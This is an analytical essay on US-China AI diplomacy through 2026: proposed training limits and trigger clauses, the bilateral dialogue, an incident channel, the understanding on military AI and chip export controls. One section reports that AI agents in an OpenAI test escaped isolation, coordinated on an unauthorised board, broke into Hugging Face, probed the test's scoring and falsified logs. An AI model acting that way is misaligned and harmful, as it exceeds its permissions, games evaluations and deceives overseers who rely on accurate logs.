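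Nobody knows the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. If it were 40 hours instead of 160, every figure in the table would be a quarter as large. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would then have to control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one. They also doubt that anyone can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system.

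A trigger based on computing power avoids part of this problem, because a company knows roughly how many operations it will use before it starts, but the number becomes a worse guide to ability every year. A serious accident would be easier to recognise than a change in ability, but it might come too late. Finke adds that someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

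Governments could also agree to a limit that takes effect when they are ready for it, for example once inspectors have found every hidden training run in an agreed series of trials. This doesn't require anyone to predict when AI will become dangerous, but a government that disliked the limit could delay the trials.

Since any trigger may be wrong, it makes sense for the first response to be small. Crossing a low threshold could start a six-month pause on the largest training runs, which would end unless governments renewed it. The pause would give governments time to decide on stronger limits if change were fast, while a false alarm would delay a few companies by six months if change were slow.

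### Objections from people who expect slow change

Strict limits on AI could concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI to a few developers for this reason, and MIRI's agreement would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. That would be a much greater concentration of power, but it is a risk only if superintelligence is near. If it isn't, the agreement would create the surveillance without preventing that concentration. Plan A addresses the problem better because it spreads AI research among more companies and countries.

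Limits also delay benefits such as medical discoveries. *Introducing Plan A* replies that its slower path would still bring faster economic growth than most AI enthusiasts expect. This won't persuade anyone who doubts the fast forecast, and the post concedes that its whole argument is wrong if AI produces only a few clever inventions in the 2040s.

A better reply is that, if adoption limits progress as the slow forecast holds, society will need years to make full use of existing models. A temporary cap on new ones would then mean giving up less than it seems. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that AI frozen at its current level would change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. The reply is weaker for MIRI's agreement, which could last long after organisations had made full use of existing models.

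People who expect slow change also object to building lasting rules around a guess, such as a limit of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues admit that they guessed their numbers, and their agreement lets the agency change them. But they deliberately chose a low limit because they think one that is too high would be far more dangerous than one that is too low. The agency could relax a number only if both governments agreed that the danger had been overestimated.

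### Objections from people who expect fast change

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that Plan A is too weak because limits on data centres might fail if researchers discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict publication and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn any dangerous method and could use it secretly. One of the scenario's authors said that Plan A does try to slow the search for better algorithms, and that a stricter alternative called Plan S might be even better.

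If Plan A is too weak to stop a race, an incident channel or a common test will not stop one either. Leaders may also sign an easy agreement and feel that they have done enough. This is a serious objection to modest steps that lead nowhere, but less serious for a register of data centres or a working network tap, since a strict treaty would need both. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their own agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations, then secure communication between officials, then notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow only after the two countries had tested their inspection methods. Friedman, who thinks Plan A is politically unrealistic, also recommends starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections.

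Kokotajlo also lists smaller steps, including a law requiring AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. This would slow the automation of AI research, the main worry under the fast forecast, and leave more computing power for ordinary users, whose adoption matters most under the slow one. The United States could pass such a law without waiting for a treaty and then invite China to do the same. But a company might disguise research as work for customers, so even a domestic law would need inspectors who could tell the difference.

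## What have governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold official talks on AI and set up an incident channel. American officials also reported an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions. Neither government had accepted any limit on how fast its companies develop AI.

### The first talks

President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

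In 2024, China and the United States co-sponsored each other's non-binding UN resolutions on AI. The American resolution, in March, promoted safe and trustworthy AI. The Chinese one, in July, called for helping poorer countries to develop the technology.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement covers a single decision, which neither country was known to be planning to hand to a machine, so they probably gave up little by agreeing to it. Even so, it came a year after the two presidents agreed to talk.

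### The Beijing summit

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. One reason was Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first suspected that the model was American hype, or a pretext for restricting China's access. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

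This gave Beijing a reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication whether or not it expected superintelligence soon. Lee adds that Chinese leaders see AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects them to write rules while speeding up development.

The Trump-Xi summit produced little on AI. China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and about a week later the United States had still issued no similar statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. Trump told reporters that the two sides had talked about shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed export controls on chips.

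### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

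Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore didn't know it had caused the incident until nine days after the attack began. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, an incident channel would have been of limited use during those nine days. The US government could have promised to investigate and denied ordering an attack, but it could not have explained what had happened.

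Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so the problem had already crossed a border.

The attack gave both governments a vivid example of what an incident channel would be for, which probably strengthened the case for one, but it did not start the talks. China had announced a dialogue two months earlier. Asia Times (2026) reports that news of planned official talks broke on 21 July, one day after OpenAI identified its agents, so the attack had very little time to prompt the plan. Mixnews' *Китай объявил о восьми договоренностях с США по итогам встречи Си Цзиньпина* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed, before the September summit, a system for the two countries to notify each other of serious incidents.

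Some Chinese commentators instead said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July.

### The September agreement

Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside trade shortly before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September.

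According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. AI was seventh on the list of eight outcomes that China published. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI agent attacked a military network.

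The American account has the same two commitments under a different name. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* quotes the White House as announcing a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for applicable technologies. China's list contains no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that two days later Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which suggests it hoped for more than a discussion of dangers.

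Neither list explained how the channel would work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how bad an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as happened at Hugging Face.

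Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should quickly be told about either kind if it affected control of nuclear weapons.

These thresholds differ greatly in practice. If the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had reached a Chinese system, the incident would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give each country earlier warning but also expose more of its secrets to the other. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

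### Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, set out American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. Pre-release testing is the part of his plan closest to the concerns of the fast forecast, although companies may already be using the models internally by the time they are tested.

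Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said at one point that the understanding covered "any military decisions" and at another that no "major military operation" would begin without a human.

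These commitments are quite different. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a navy might let them fire automatically. That would break the first commitment but probably not the second.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, but did not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding.

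Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's account of the conversation, which may well be accurate. But Chinese officers have no public text to follow, and American officers have only a television interview. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is firmer because it is much narrower.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, supports the idea behind the understanding. He told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He also said that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

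On 20 November, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for superintelligence because "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. This was still a change from September, when he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails. He was also under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

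| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talk of shared safety standards, with no announcement of a dialogue in the week after | An AI dialogue, with no date |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, an incident channel and a shared term | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in November and an incident channel |
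| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, and "joint guardrails" to come | Cooperation on safety risks, and AI under human control |

### Has any of it started?

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. Both governments expected a session in November, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI there, but neither Xinhua's report of their meeting nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials.

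There is no clear sign that the incident channel is operating yet either. In his speech more than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The domestic reporting rules that Triolo describes could take some time to put in place, and without them a government may have nothing to report.

Trump and Xi will have another chance to make progress at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). New technologies are among the summit's main themes, along with deregulation and energy security, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The two leaders will have to divide their time between AI and trade. Their tariff truce lasts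 only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) in the Straits Times.

### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his government made it harder for Chinese companies to use American AI chips. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could often rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to stop this (BIS 2026, dated 15 November).

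Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement applies worldwide, and also covers chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at full speed, that many chips would take about 15 days to reach the amount of training computation that MIRI's proposed agreement would ban.

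The rule also requires licences to ship some advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It would take effect on publication, which the bureau planned for 19 November, the day the presidents met.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the American law firm WilmerHale, takes this as evidence of a split within the government. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Bessent's Treasury therefore helped to tighten the controls in the same month that he presented the case for talks.

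Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition does not prevent an agreement on keeping humans in command. These two positions are consistent as long as the talks cover only conduct. If the talks moved on to limits on training, China would have reason to ask for relief from the controls in exchange.

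China has also restricted the chip trade. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell it the H200, an advanced chip a step behind the company's best, but CSIS said in May that reportedly none had arrived because Beijing had limited purchases. Bessent said in November that China was still placing few orders.

The rule might unintentionally help a later agreement. Suppliers are expected to keep records showing that foreign data centres have checked their customers' identity and ownership. Inspectors would need much the same information to verify a limit on training. China would be unlikely to trust records that American companies had collected to keep chips away from it, but data centre operators would at least be used to providing the information.

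Neither the United States nor China has offered to slow AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". China wants AI under human control but has continued to promote its rapid adoption. Some American politicians want much stricter limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

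### Summits and the United Nations

The wider international effort includes far more countries but requires less of them. At the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, made the strictest promise of the series. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. This is a kind of trigger clause, but each company sets its own limits and no government enforces them.

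Later hosts put less emphasis on safety. France held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel can inform governments, but American opposition makes it an unlikely place to negotiate limits on American companies.

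The *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing governments have to a shared forecast. Its February 2026 edition treated three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because companies run short of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The United States backed the first edition but not this one. A diplomat can therefore cite the report as a good reason to plan for both superintelligence within years and a transformation over decades, but not as a reason to choose one forecast over the other.

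### A ceiling or a foundation?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence.

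Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Researchers at Fudan University call the long-term prospects promising. Triolo would go further than an incident channel, and suggested in the DigiChina forum that Washington consider including China in arrangements that use advanced AI to protect critical infrastructure.

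The Geneva talks are the best evidence for McGuire's view, since a modest start produced one sentence on nuclear weapons and then nothing for more than a year. Sisson can point to 2026, when each meeting between Trump and Xi added something to the last. Both governments put the dialogue and the channel in writing, but the newest commitments, the military understanding and the guardrails, are known only from what American officials said afterwards. If China confirmed either in writing, that would be the first good evidence that the process was going further than McGuire expects.

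### Which forecast does this record fit?

The dialogue's American name is weak evidence that the Trump administration endorses the fast forecast, because the administration uses "super intelligence" as its ordinary word for AI, including for the chips in its export rule. Trump can therefore sign an agreement on superintelligence without expecting any system that far exceeds the best humans.

Governments usually make commitments like these early in building confidence. They suit the slow forecast fairly well, because officials could add rules as they learn. A government that took the fast forecast seriously would probably want to know about unreleased models and automated research, but no published commitment covers either. If the dialogue met every six months, officials would have only two or three sessions before 2028, when AI might already have overtaken top experts under the AI Futures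 Project's November forecast.

Agreeing to a hotline and refusing everything else does not prove that either government expects slow change. Leaders who feared a rapid takeoff might do the same if they distrusted their rival and wanted to win.
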